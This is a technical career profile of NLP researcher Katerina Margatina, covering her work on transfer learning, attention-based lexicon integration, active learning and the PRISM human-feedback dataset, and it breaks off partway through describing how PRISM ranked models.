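# Katerina Margatina: a research career from Athens to Sheffield and Amazon

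## Engineering studies and first language research in Athens

Katerina Margatina is a Greek researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to analyse and produce human language. She trained as an electrical and computer engineer in Athens, earned a doctorate at the University of Sheffield, and has since published from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Her papers cover, in roughly this order, how to reuse a trained model for a new task, which examples people should label for it, how to record disagreement between people, and how to test models in use. She also co-authored PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. She published her earliest paper under the fuller form of her first name, Aikaterini.

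The dates below up to 2023 come from the CV on Margatina's website. Later dates come from her doctoral thesis, *Exploring Active Learning Algorithms for Data Efficient Language Models* (2024), and two joint papers, *A Study on Leveraging Search and Self-Feedback for Agent Reasoning* (K, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) and *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025).

| Dates | Post or milestone |
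|---|---|
| September 2012 – July 2019 | Joint bachelor's and master's degree in electrical and computer engineering, National Technical University of Athens (NTUA) |
| January – July 2016 | Exchange semester, Universidad Carlos III de Madrid |
| November 2018 – July 2019 | Machine learning engineer, DeepSea Technologies, Piraeus |
| From October 2019 | Doctoral student, University of Sheffield |
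| June 2021 – February 2022 | Visiting doctoral student, University of Copenhagen |
| April – August 2022 | Applied scientist intern, Amazon Web Services, New York |
| August 2022 – March 2023 | Research scientist intern, Meta, London |
| July 2024 | Date on the Sheffield doctoral thesis |
| February and June 2025 | Amazon Web Services affiliation on two papers |

Margatina's job on the artificial intelligence team at DeepSea Technologies, a Greek startup, overlapped with the last months of her degree. She wrote her diploma thesis, *Transfer Learning and Attention-based Conditioning Methods for Natural Language Processing*, under Alexandros Potamianos and presented it in July 2019. In a short account for ACM-W, which supports women in computing, she said the work took a year and a half. The two papers she published as a student covered the same topics, transfer learning in 2018 and attention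 in 2019.

### Pretrained models and attention around 2018

A typical NLP system of the time processed a sentence in layers. An embedding layer replaced each word with a list of a few hundred numbers, and words used in similar ways had similar lists. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) then processed the words in order, updating its state, a list of numbers that summarised the words so far. The state after word $i$ is written $h_i$. A last layer turned this summary into a probability for each possible answer. Training adjusted the weights, the numbers inside these layers, until the system's answers fitted a set of texts that people had labelled with the correct answers.

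A language model estimates the probability of the next word from the words before it. Any text already contains the next word, so the model can be trained on plain text, which is nearly free, without paying anyone to label examples. Researchers could therefore pretrain a model on millions of sentences, keep its weights, give it a new last layer and fine-tune it, which means continuing to train it on the labelled examples of one task. Fine-tuning is a form of transfer learning, the general practice of using what a model learned on one task or body of data to do better on another. A known hazard of transfer learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which the updates for the new task overwrite what the model had learned before.

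Attention addresses a separate difficulty: some words in a sentence matter far more than others for the answer. An attention layer gives every word a score and represents the whole sentence as a weighted sum:

$$a_i = \mathrm{softmax}\big(v_a^{\top} f(h_i)\big), \qquad r = \sum_{i=1}^{T} a_i h_i, \qquad f(h_i) = \tanh(W_a h_i + b_a)$$

Here $T$ is the number of words, and training sets the values of $W_a$, $b_a$ and $v_a$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $a_i$ that add up to 1, so a word with a weight near 1 largely determines the sentence's representation $r$.

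Much larger pretrained models have since made most of this assembly unnecessary for such tasks. A user can describe the task in a prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples, without changing the model's weights, as Alkhouli and colleagues did in their 2025 tests.

### The missing emotion word

Margatina's first publication came out of a 2018 competition, the Implicit Emotion Shared Task (IEST). The organisers removed one emotion word from each tweet, and teams had to predict which of six emotions it expressed: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. In the invented example "I was so ___ that they left without us", both "angry" and "sad" fit, and only the rest of the tweet could show which was meant. The organisers ranked teams by macro F1. For each emotion, F1 combines the share of a system's predictions of that emotion that are correct with the share of tweets expressing it that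 the system identifies. Macro F1 is the average over the six emotions, and a perfect score is 1.

*NTUA-SLP at IEST 2018* (2018) described the Athens entry. Alexandra Chronopoulou and Margatina contributed equally, and their co-authors were Christos Baziotis and Potamianos. "SLP" matches the name of NTUA's Speech & Language Processing Lab, where Paraskevopoulos later completed a doctorate under Potamianos (*Cognitively Motivated Machine Learning for Dimensionality Reduction and Domain Adaptation*, 2024).

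The entry pooled the predictions of an ensemble of two-layer LSTMs with attention, which differed in their pretraining. The simplest started with only word embeddings, which the team had trained on 550 million English tweets. The team first trained another model to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral, using 56,000 labelled tweets, and then gave it a new last layer for the six emotions. For the rest, the team pretrained language models on between 2 and 5 million tweets, fine-tuned them on the competition's text, and moved their embedding and LSTM layers into an emotion classifier.

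To limit forgetting, the team unfroze the pretrained layers in stages, a simplified form of a technique that Howard and Ruder had published the same year. At first only the new output layer trained; the LSTM layers joined after some passes through the data, and the embeddings came last. The team also noticed that filling a gap in a sentence is close to what a language model does anyway. The LSTM's state just before the gap carries the model's expectations about the missing word, so they attached that state to the output of the attention layer:

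$$r' = r \parallel h_{\text{implicit}}$$

where $\parallel$ means joining two lists end to end.

On the development data, two baselines that ignored word order scored 0.601 and 0.605. Staged unfreezing and the extra state together raised the language-model approach's score from 0.675 to 0.682. Averaging all the models' probabilities gave 0.702. This ensemble scored 0.703 on the official test and placed third among 30 teams.

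Chronopoulou and colleagues credited the language models with the largest contribution to the ensemble, and the scores partly support this. Embeddings and language models together reached 0.701, and adding the sentiment model improved that very little. On their own, however, the language models scored lower than a network with only pretrained embeddings, which reached 0.684 when it read each tweet in both directions. The language models read in one direction only, and the team guessed that two-way versions would have scored higher. They also found that pretraining on 2 million tweets with emotion words worked better than pretraining on 5 million random ones (0.682 against 0.675), though the difference is small and based on a single score for each.

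The two teams ahead of them also relied on pretraining. Rozental, Fleischer and Kelrich (2018), in *Amobee at IEST 2018*, won with a score of 0.7145, using language models they had trained on a large Twitter dataset. Balazs, Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo (2018), in *IIIDYT at IEST 2018*, scored 0.710 with ELMo, a pretrained model whose representation of a word depends on the sentence around it. Because three different designs finished within about 0.012 of each other, the competition is better evidence for pretraining in general than for the Athens team's particular method.

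### Feeding word lists into attention

Older sentiment systems relied on lexicons, lists that mark each word as positive, angry and so on, but embeddings had largely replaced them. In *Attention-based Conditioning Methods for External Knowledge Integration*, Margatina, Baziotis and Potamianos (2019) tested whether lexicons still contained information that a neural network could use, and where in the network to add it. Researchers usually added it at the input, next to the embeddings, but they added it at the attention layer. A survey from the same year, *Attention in Natural Language Processing* (2019), also presents attention as a place to add outside knowledge.

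The method first looks up each word in six lexicons and joins the entries into a vector $c(w_i)$ of 99 numbers. Of these, 73 come from the psycho-linguistic lexicon LIWC, 19 come from an emotion lexicon, and the rest record sentiment. A word missing from a lexicon gets zeros there. The attention formula then uses $f(h_i, c(w_i))$, a function of both the LSTM state and the lexicon vector, in place of $f(h_i)$. Margatina and her co-authors compared three such functions.

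*Concatenation* joins the two vectors and lets training weigh them together:

$$f_c = \tanh\big(W_c[h_i \parallel c(w_i)] + b_c\big)$$

*Gating* turns the lexicon vector into a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, using the sigmoid function $\sigma$, and multiplies the state by it entry by entry ($\odot$). Entries with a mask value near 0 drop out of the score:

$$f_g = \sigma\big(W_g c(w_i) + b_g\big) \odot h_i$$

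The *affine transformation* uses the lexicon vector to stretch each entry of the state and then to shift it. One learned weight matrix and bias turn $c(w_i)$ into the stretch $\gamma$, and a second pair turns it into the shift $\beta$:

$$f_a = \gamma \odot h_i + \beta$$

Gating is the special case of this last formula in which the shift $\beta$ is zero and the stretch $\gamma$ stays between 0 and 1. In all three methods, the lexicons affect only the weights $a_i$. The result $r$ is still a weighted sum of the original states $h_i$, so the lexicons change how much each word counts but not its content.

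The experiments covered six public datasets. The scores below are percentages, averaged over ten runs, with accuracy for SST-5 and F1 for the others.

| Dataset and task | Training examples | No lexicons | Lexicons at input | Concatenation | Gating | Affine | Gating + input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, film-review sentiment | 9,645 | 43.5 | 43.3 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 43.2 | 46.2 |
| Sent17, Twitter sentiment | 49,570 | 68.3 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
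| PsychExp, emotion in accounts of experiences | 1,000 | 53.2 | 57.1 | 54.3 | 53.4 | 53.1 | 57.2 |
| Irony18, irony on Twitter | 3,834 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.4 | 48.5 | 45.3 | 48.4 |
| SCv1, sarcasm in debate forums | 1,000 | 64.1 | 64.2 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 60.3 | 64.9 |
| SCv2, sarcasm in debate forums | 1,000 | 74.0 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 74.4 |

Gating beat the network without lexicons on all six datasets, by 0.2 to 2.2 points. Several of these margins are smaller than the variation between runs. On SCv2, for example, the gain is 0.3 points, and the two standard deviations are 0.7 and 1.2. The largest gains came from combining gating with lexicons at the input. On PsychExp, the input lexicons accounted for nearly all of the gain. On SST-5, neither change helped much alone, but together they added 2.7 points. The combined version slightly exceeded the best published results on Sent17 (68.5)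 and PsychExp (57.0), but was 5.5 points below the best on SST-5.

The affine transformation, the most flexible of the three, did worst. On SCv1 it scored 3.8 points below the network with no lexicons. Margatina and colleagues thought its extra capacity was probably the cause, since the effect was strongest on the smaller datasets. She presented the work as a poster in Florence in July 2019, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), one of the field's main conferences.

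### Androutsopoulos's group and the 2020 paper

Ion Androutsopoulos organised a weekly NLP meeting at the Athens University of Economics and Business. An earlier CV by Margatina lists an October 2018 talk there on an "Affective Self-Attention Mechanism for Text Classification", then work in progress. The public code for the ACL paper is named "affective-attention", so the talk very likely presented an early version of that paper.

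Two years later, *Domain Adversarial Fine-Tuning as an Effective Regularizer* (Vernikos, Margatina and colleagues, 2020) returned to the problem of forgetting. Giorgos Vernikos was at NTUA, Chronopoulou had moved to Munich and Margatina to Sheffield, and Androutsopoulos was the fourth author. Margatina's doctoral thesis lists the paper among work from her PhD years that is not directly related to the thesis subject. She had shown a poster on adversarial fine-tuning in London in October 2019, the month she started at Sheffield, which suggests that the idea began in Athens.

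The method, AFTER, needs labelled data for the task and a second, unlabelled collection from a different domain, such as news, product reviews or medical papers. While the pretrained model learns the task, a small extra classifier learns to tell from the model's internal representation which collection a text came from. The model trains on a joint loss, a loss being a measure of error that training tries to lower:

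$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AFTER}} = L_{\text{Main}} - \lambda L_{\text{Domain}}, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

Because of the minus sign, training adjusts the pretrained model's weights to lower the task error and raise the domain classifier's error, while adjusting the classifier's own weights to lower the classifier's error. A gradient reversal layer between the model and the classifier implements this by passing the representation forward unchanged and flipping the sign of the gradient on the way back. When the classifier can no longer tell the two collections apart, the representation contains little that is specific to the task's texts, and Vernikos and colleagues expected more of the general knowledge from pretraining to survive.

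They tested AFTER on four tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, using two pretrained models, BERT and XLNet. With the best second collection for each task, BERT's score rose from 55.5 to 57.3 on judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA), from 92.0 to 92.6 on film-review sentiment, from 85.4 to 87.5 on spotting paraphrases (MRPC), and from 64.3 to 64.8 on deciding whether one text follows from another (RTE). XLNet gained 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 points on the last three. These figures are averages of five runs on validation data, which Vernikos and colleagues also used to choose $\lambda$, so the scores probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat.

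On RTE, BERT did worse with medical or mathematical text as the second collection than with ordinary fine-tuning. Vernikos and colleagues pointed out that RTE draws on Wikipedia, as BERT's pretraining did, which left little for the method to preserve. BERT's error at predicting hidden words was lowest on RTE. They concluded that AFTER helps more the further a task lies from the pretraining text, but film reviews do not fit that pattern, since they had the highest word-prediction error and the smallest relative gain of the four tasks. Short sentences may account for part of that error, and a model already at 92% has little room to improve.

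A control experiment separated the effect of adversarial training from that of simply adding text. It flipped the sign of $\lambda$, so that the model learned to make the two collections easier to tell apart. BERT then scored 56.5 on CoLA and 86.7 on MRPC, below AFTER but above ordinary fine-tuning. More than half of the improvement on these two tasks therefore remained with the adversarial training reversed.

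## The Sheffield doctorate: choosing which examples people should label

Margatina began her doctorate in computer science at the University of Sheffield in October 2019, under Nikolaos Aletras. His staff page lists him as head of the university's NLP research group and a former research scientist at Amazon. A three-year Amazon Alexa Fellowship funded her place, according to her CV. The repository record for her thesis names Aletras as the only supervisor, but Loïc Barrault, who co-authored two of the thesis's papers, co-supervised at least one of the projects. The record gives a deposit date of 3 December 2024, five months after the date on the title page.

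The thesis reprints four papers and states each author's contribution. Margatina was lead author of all four and ran the experiments in the three that have them. The papers all concern the cost of labeling, which usually limits a project to labeling a small part of the text it has collected.

### The active learning loop

Suppose a publisher has 100,000 unsorted news articles and can pay people to assign topics to 5,000 of them. It could choose the 5,000 at random. Active learning chooses them in rounds, using the model under training as a guide:

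1. People label a small starting set, and the model trains on it.
2. An acquisition function, the rule for choosing, gives every unlabelled text in the pool a score.
3. People label the batch with the best scores, which then joins the training set.
4. The model trains again on the larger set, and the loop repeats until the money runs out or the accuracy is good enough.

Random choice is the standard to beat. If a model trained on 5,000 random articles does just as well, the scoring was wasted effort.

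Most acquisition functions look for uncertainty, diversity or a mixture of the two. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the model's prediction, where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that text $x$ belongs to class $c$:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

With two classes, entropy is highest when the model gives each a probability of 0.5, and it falls to zero when one class has a probability of 1. A diversity method groups similar texts into clusters and takes some from each, without using the model's predictions. Uncertainty sampling can fill a batch with near-copies of one confusing text. With diversity sampling, people may be paid to label varied texts that the model already handles well.

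### Contrastive Active Learning

In *Active Learning by Acquiring Contrastive Examples* (2021), Margatina, Vernikos and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with Contrastive Active Learning (CAL). CAL selects texts that the model represents much like some labelled texts but classifies differently. Aletras had suggested looking for a better acquisition function. Margatina developed the algorithm, and Vernikos and Barrault helped shape it.

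For each unlabelled text $x$, CAL finds the $k$ labelled texts $x_1, \dots, x_k$ whose internal representations in the model lie closest to it. It then compares the model's predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical predictions and grows as they move apart:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x_i)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

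CAL sends the texts with the highest scores to the labellers. For example, in a task with two classes, two labelled neighbours might have predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2). A candidate with a prediction of (0.6, 0.4) has divergences of 0.226 and 0.092, so it scores about 0.16. It would be chosen over a candidate at (0.85, 0.15), which has divergences of 0.011 and 0.009 and scores about 0.01.

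Entropy would make the same choice here, but the two methods can choose differently. CAL measures how much the model's prediction for a candidate differs from its predictions for similar texts, which often, but not always, goes along with uncertainty. If the neighbours of the (0.6, 0.4) candidate were also at (0.6, 0.4), its CAL score would drop to zero and its entropy would stay the same. With the original neighbours, a candidate at (0.1, 0.9) would score about 1.56, even though the model is fairly sure about it.

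The experiments fine-tuned BERT on seven datasets covering film-review sentiment (IMDB and SST-2), topics in news, encyclopedia and medical text (AG News, DBpedia and PubMed), question-and-answer matching (QNLI) and duplicate questions (QQP). Each run started with 1% of the pool labelled and added 2% per round until it reached 15%. The datasets already had labels, so instead of asking a person, the program revealed a text's label when a method picked it.

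CAL was clearly ahead on DBpedia, PubMed and AG News, and slightly ahead of entropy on IMDB, QNLI and QQP. Most methods were level on SST-2. The table gives each method's percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs, on text from a different source than the training data. It also gives the time each method took to choose a batch on the three smallest datasets.

| Method | What it looks for | SST-2, tested on IMDB | IMDB, tested on SST-2 | QQP, tested on Twitter paraphrases | Seconds per batch |
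|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 76.3 | 82.5 | 85.9 | 0 |
| Entropy | Uncertainty | 75.4 | 85.5 | 85.1 | 128 |
| BERT k-means | Diversity | 76.0 | 85.0 | – | 1,721 |
| ALPS | Both, using the pretrained model's word-prediction errors | 77.1 | 83.7 | 84.8 | 378 |
| BADGE | Both, using gradients | 76.4 | 85.2 | – | 14,109 |
| CAL | Disagreement with similar texts | 79.0 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 387 |

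CAL has a convincing lead in only the first of the three accuracy columns. The differences in the other two are mostly smaller than the variation between runs. Margatina and colleagues concluded that no acquisition function beats all the others by a large margin.

They also tried CAL in reverse on AG News, picking the texts with the lowest scores. Accuracy did not rise as the training set grew to 15% of the pool. In her thesis, Margatina pointed out that training on a random 2% of the data gave better results than training on this 15%, and took this as clear evidence that easy, repetitive examples can limit a model's performance.

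Their explanation of why CAL beats entropy sampling is less convincing. The two methods chose almost equally uncertain texts, with an average entropy of 0.231 for CAL and 0.240 for entropy sampling, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for the other methods. The researchers attribute CAL's advantage to more "representative" choices, because it scored highest on that measure (2.693, compared with 2.442 for entropy sampling and 1.848 for random sampling). But the printed formula is one divided by the density of similar texts around each choice, so a higher score means that a method chose texts from sparser parts of the pool. Random sampling, which should reflect the pool, scored lowest. By that formula, CAL chose the least typical texts of the six methods, and the researchers mention outliers as a possible problem in a footnote.

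### Adapting the model before choosing

An acquisition function that relies on a model's predictions depends on how good those predictions are, and early in the active learning loop the model has seen very few labels. Margatina, Barrault and Aletras addressed this problem in *On the Importance of Effectively Adapting Pretrained Language Models for Active Learning* (2022), the opening paper in Margatina's thesis. They made two changes to the training and kept entropy as the acquisition function.

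Before the loop began, they continued BERT's pretraining on the whole unlabelled pool for 100,000 steps, to adapt the model to the kind of text it would classify. They then fine-tuned it for longer in each round. The standard recipe makes three passes through the training data, which is too few for a hundred examples, so they allowed up to 20 and stopped early once the error on a separate validation set no longer fell. They also capped the warm-up, the opening phase in which weight updates gradually get larger, at 100 steps, because 20 planned passes over a large training set would otherwise make that phase far too long.

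With both changes, the model needed about 2% of the data on DBpedia, 8% on SST-2, 12% on AG News and nearly 10% on TREC-6, a small set of questions sorted by type, to match the accuracy of training on the full dataset. After the first round, with 2% of the data labelled, it was more accurate than standard BERT with entropy by 45 points on TREC-6, 30 on DBpedia and 12 on IMDB. Longer fine-tuning brought large gains on TREC-6 but none on AG News, where the improvement came from the extra pretraining.

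With standard training, the different acquisition functions produced similar accuracy curves. Margatina, Barrault and Aletras concluded that how the model is trained can matter more than which examples it gets. This makes CAL somewhat less important, and its advantage over entropy was already small. Margatina later commented that several acquisition functions give similar results once the model is strong, and that the exact fine-tuning recipe is probably out of date.

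The percentages exclude the labelled validation texts used to decide when to stop training. On DBpedia, 2% of the pool is 400 labelled texts, but the validation set held another 2,000. On SST-2, the validation set held 6,700, more than the roughly 4,850 training labels. A real project would have to pay for the validation labels too, or do without them.

### Choosing examples for a prompt

Large language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt (in-context learning), which greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but someone still has to choose and label those examples. During her internship at Meta's research lab in London, where Timo Schick and Jane Dwivedi-Yu advised her, Margatina proposed treating this choice as a single round of active learning, since the model is not retrained.

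Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, tested 15 models from the GPT and OPT families, with between about 125 million and 30 billion parameters (weights). The 24 tasks comprised 15 in classification and 9 with multiple-choice questions, and each prompt normally held 16 examples. Besides random choice, they compared three methods:

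- *Diversity* sorted the pool into 16 clusters by meaning and took one example from each.
- *Uncertainty* took the examples with the highest perplexity, a measure of how hard the model finds it to predict the words of a text.
- *Similarity* took the 16 examples closest in meaning to the test question.

Choosing similar examples worked best, by a wide margin in classification, and choosing diverse ones usually came second. On average across the classification tasks, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 performed better with similar examples than GPT-NeoX, a model about 160 times its size, did with random ones. Performance dropped sharply when the team used the least similar examples. It also dropped on nearly all the datasets they checked when they kept the similar examples but gave them random labels, so the models were using the labels as well as the topic.

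The paper acknowledges that similarity has an unfair advantage in this comparison. The diversity and uncertainty methods select one set of 16 examples for the whole task, so people label only 16 texts. The similarity method selects a new set for every test question and could use any text in the pool, so the whole pool may need labels. It therefore makes good use of existing labels but does little to reduce the need for new ones. The ranking also depended on the metric, with similarity leading on F1 and diversity on accuracy in a comparison of three GPT models.

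Uncertainty, normally among the strongest methods in active learning, did worst overall. Part of the reason is probably how it was measured. In a fine-tuned classifier, the entropy of the label probabilities reflects doubt about the label. The models here had no classification layer, so uncertainty was measured by perplexity, which reflects how surprising the wording is. A complaint full of typing errors may have high perplexity and an obvious label. Another reason is that a hard example in fine-tuning changes the weights and can correct a mistake, whereas in a prompt it serves only as a pattern to copy, so an odd example is a poor guide. The experiments did not separate these causes, but Margatina and colleagues noted that Gonen and colleagues had also found, in 2022, that prompts with lower perplexity work better.

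Model size may affect how useful uncertain examples are. The smaller GPT-2 models did better with the least uncertain examples, while larger models began to benefit from the most uncertain ones, most clearly the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. This trend appeared within one family of models, and the overall ranking of the methods stayed the same at every size.

### What simulated labelling leaves out

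All these experiments used datasets that already had labels. Margatina and Aletras (2023) questioned that practice in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*. Nearly everyone in the field follows it, because paying people to label a fresh batch for every method and every round would be too expensive. They accepted that research needs simulation, but worried that a method that works only in simulation could waste its users' labelling budget, which they couldn't recover by retraining the model.

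Several of their objections concern information that would be unavailable in practice or effort that simulations ignore. Researchers often choose a starting set with the right mix of classes, which no one would know before labelling. They assume that every text takes the same effort to label, although texts that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. They rarely tune the models, since even a modest study with five acquisition functions, ten rounds, five random seeds and five datasets requires training 1,250 models. They seldom check whether examples chosen with one model help to train another, even though datasets tend to stay in use longer than models.

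Whether simulation makes active learning look better or worse than it really is remains open. Margatina and Aletras set out a case for each:

- *Simulation understates it.* Published datasets have been cleaned, often by removing texts on which labellers disagreed. What is left may be so uniform that any sample is about as good as another, which helps random choice. Where a dataset does contain errors and nonsense, uncertainty methods seek them out, and no one is there to throw them away as a real labelling team might.
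- *Simulation overstates it.* Balanced classes make the task easier than it would be with raw text from the web. Most datasets also come from a single period, while the language a working system meets keeps changing.

They leaned towards the view that simulation understates the benefit, but called this a hypothesis. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023), by Ard Snijders, Douwe Kiela and Margatina, gives it some support. The study grew out of the master's project of Snijders, a University of Amsterdam student advised by Kiela and Margatina. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the pool of unlabelled examples came from several sources. As Margatina and Aletras summarise it, uncertainty methods did badly because they kept choosing groups of outliers, but beat random choice once the team removed the hardest examples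 from the pool. A real project would need some way to recognise those examples before paying for their labels.

The objections apply to the two earlier papers to different degrees. The CAL experiments did start with the true mix of classes. CAL also selects texts that the model finds confusing, so labelling 15% of a pool could take people well over 15% of the time needed to label all of it. Its ranking against the other methods is less affected, since all were tested under the same conditions, but its lead was small enough that messier text could change the order. The 2022 result depends less on who supplies the labels, because much of the gain came from unlabelled text and longer training, but it assumes a pool of clean text that all belongs to the task.

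In their guidelines, they recommend that researchers report every detail, including failed runs, and compare many methods across domains and in languages other than English. They also recommend reporting results over several random seeds, analysing which examples each method chose, and releasing the code and the chosen data. The CAL paper already did some of this, with five seeds, public code and an analysis of the selected texts.

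### Active learning since 2025

People who work with large language models still see a need for labelled data. For *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people in the field between December 2024 and January 2025. Among the 138 who had ever been short of labelled data, 94% agreed that the shortage still limits what they can do. Sixty-three respondents had used active learning, but that share is probably higher than in the field as a whole because the team had invited 601 people who had published on the subject.

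In practice, projects have stayed closer to the first two thesis papers than to the third. Of 33 projects since 2020 in which people did the labelling, only two used a model with more than a billion parameters, and the most common way to choose examples was by the model's uncertainty. Respondents rated 91% of the projects successful, but only 67% said active learning itself had been effective. Many expected language models to take over some of the labelling. Romberg and colleagues were wary of this, citing a 2025 study by Baumann and colleagues in which labels from language models led to wrong statistical conclusions in more than a third of cases.

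Researchers are still studying how to choose prompt examples. Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026), in *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, tested whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt, could identify good examples. They worked mainly with two models of about 3 billion parameters and put one example in each prompt. The choice of example mattered, since some examples reduced accuracy below the model's accuracy with none. But no activation score correlated with performance more strongly than 0.33, and in their detailed test on science questions none of the scores picked out the best example. Osman and colleagues recommend trying other signals, such as attention weights or model uncertainty, although uncertainty had done worst in the 2023 experiments.

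## Disagreement between people and the PRISM dataset

The active learning experiments treated each text as having one correct label. For some questions, however, disagreement between labellers is worth keeping. Two people can understand the same comment and still disagree about whether it is offensive. During her stay at the University of Copenhagen in 2021 and 2022, Margatina worked with Anders Søgaard's group on learning from disagreement and on cross-cultural NLP.

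### Culture as well as language

Margatina and 13 co-authors, most of them at Copenhagen, argued in the survey *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) that language technology has to suit people's cultures as well as their languages. English speakers do not share one set of values, and a fairly uniform culture can span several languages, as in the Nordic countries.

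They described four ways in which cultures differ:

- *Form and style.* An offer of help phrased as a command is normal in Polish and rude in English.
- *Common ground.* People rely on shared concepts and knowledge, and these do not always translate. In a dataset built around concepts from several non-Western cultures, about a quarter had no match in a standard English word database.
- *Aboutness*, or what people care to talk about. Beer reviews are a common test for sentiment systems but mean little where nobody drinks beer.
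- *Objectives and values.* Researchers usually want summaries to be brief and translations to be fluent, but users may have other priorities.

They recommended that data collectors recruit varied labellers and release every label, including the conflicting ones. People may disagree systematically about subjects such as hate speech because their values differ, and a single majority label hides that. They left open how to respect a culture's values when doing so can mean preserving attitudes that harm some of its own members. They advised working with people from the culture, who can best judge which attitudes outsiders may reasonably challenge.

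### A workshop, two grants and twelve authors

In 2022 Margatina co-organised the first workshop on dynamic adversarial data collection, in which people write examples meant to make a model fail. She lists nine editors of its proceedings, including Max Bartolo, Hannah Rose Kirk and Adina Williams, who all later worked with her on PRISM.

The CV lists two grants from this period. In 2022, Meta awarded $46,825 for "Adversarial NERDs: Optimising feedback between humans-and-model-in-the-loop", a proposal by Margatina, Kirk and Scott Hale. Paul Röttger and Bertie Vidgen joined the group for "The PERDI Project" (personalised and diverse feedback), which received $20,000 in computing credits from Microsoft in 2023.

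The Meta grant supported PRISM. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) acknowledge a Meta grant with almost the same subtitle as the one in Margatina's CV. The link to the Microsoft credits is slightly less certain, because the paper acknowledges computing support from the same Microsoft programme but does not use the name PERDI. However, all five people on that proposal are PRISM authors, and they are the five listed as having designed the data collection.

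Kirk, then a doctoral student at Oxford, is the first of the twelve authors and Margatina the fifth. The contribution statement credits the project's conception to Kirk, Hale and Vidgen. It lists Margatina under the design of the data collection and, with Kirk and Andrew Bean, under metadata processing. The processing involved running software on every text to detect its language, personal information and harmful content. The software flagged 167 texts by participants as containing personal information, but a manual check found that none did. The paper lists Margatina's affiliation as Amazon, with a note that she did the work at Sheffield.

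Kirk and colleagues' PRISM paper won the best paper award in the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS 2024, one of the main machine learning conferences. Margatina's CV, website and publication list include no interview or essay in which she gives her own views on human feedback, alignment or AI risk.

### How PRISM collected its ratings

Developers use human feedback, meaning ratings of model answers or choices between them, to train language models to give answers that people prefer. Most feedback datasets record only which of two answers someone chose, with little about that person. In *Introducing PRISM*, an announcement by MLCommons, whose Dynabench platform hosted PRISM's conversations, Kirk said the field could no longer assume a "generic human". PRISM links every rating to an anonymous ID and a profile of the person who gave it.

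The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, in November and December 2023. Participants had to be fluent in English and, according to their Prolific profiles, live in the country where they were born. The team aimed to match two samples, of 386 people in the US and 341 in the UK, to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, it ran separate studies, mostly country by country, so that workers from the most active countries would not fill every place. It paid £9 an hour for the task, which took 70 minutes on average.

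| What PRISM contains | Number |
|---|---|
| People who completed the survey | 1,500 |
| People who also talked to the models | 1,396 |
| Countries of birth | 75 |
| Countries of residence | 38 |
| Language models | 21 |
| Conversations | 8,011 |
| – on any subject | 3,113 |
| – about the participant's values | 2,460 |
| – about a controversial subject | 2,438 |
| Scored answers | 68,371 |

Participants first completed a survey in which they gave their background and their experience with language models, described their values, and wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary AI how to behave. They also rated the importance of various qualities in a model from 0 to 100. Most rated factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness highly, with averages between 86 and 89. They agreed much less on whether a model should reflect their own values, where the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26.

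Each person was then asked to hold six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something people around them would disagree on. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation and gave two answers at each later turn, which the participant also rated. Afterwards, participants explained what had mattered in their choice and commented on the whole conversation.

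Kirk and colleagues preferred scores to simple choices because scores also show how strong a preference is. Scores of 90, 85 and 10 give the same ranking as 90, 15 and 10, but the middle answer is nearly as good as the best in the first case and nearly as bad as the worst in the second. However, people use sliders inconsistently, and one person's 70 may be another's 50. The team later thought it might have been wiser to ask for rankings as well.

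### Who asks, who ranks and who decides

The paper examined the subjects people raise, the models they prefer, and what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone else.

The team used software to group 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics, and tested whether people's backgrounds predicted their topics, controlling for the type of conversation. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. About 11% of the estimated effects were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%, so background mattered, but most effects were too weak to detect. People from different backgrounds also often asked nearly the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants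 asked whether God exists. Even when people asked such similar questions, they differed in the answers they preferred.

To rank the models, the team compared the scores of each pair that had answered the same opening message. They then imagined someone moving at random from model to model, more often towards those that won their comparisons. A model's score $\pi_j$ is the share of time this person would spend on it in the long run:

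$$\pi_j = \sum_i \pi_i P_{ij}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the chance of moving from model $i$ to model $j$. It rises with the share of comparisons between them that $j$ won. Beating a highly ranked model therefore counts for more than beating a weak one.

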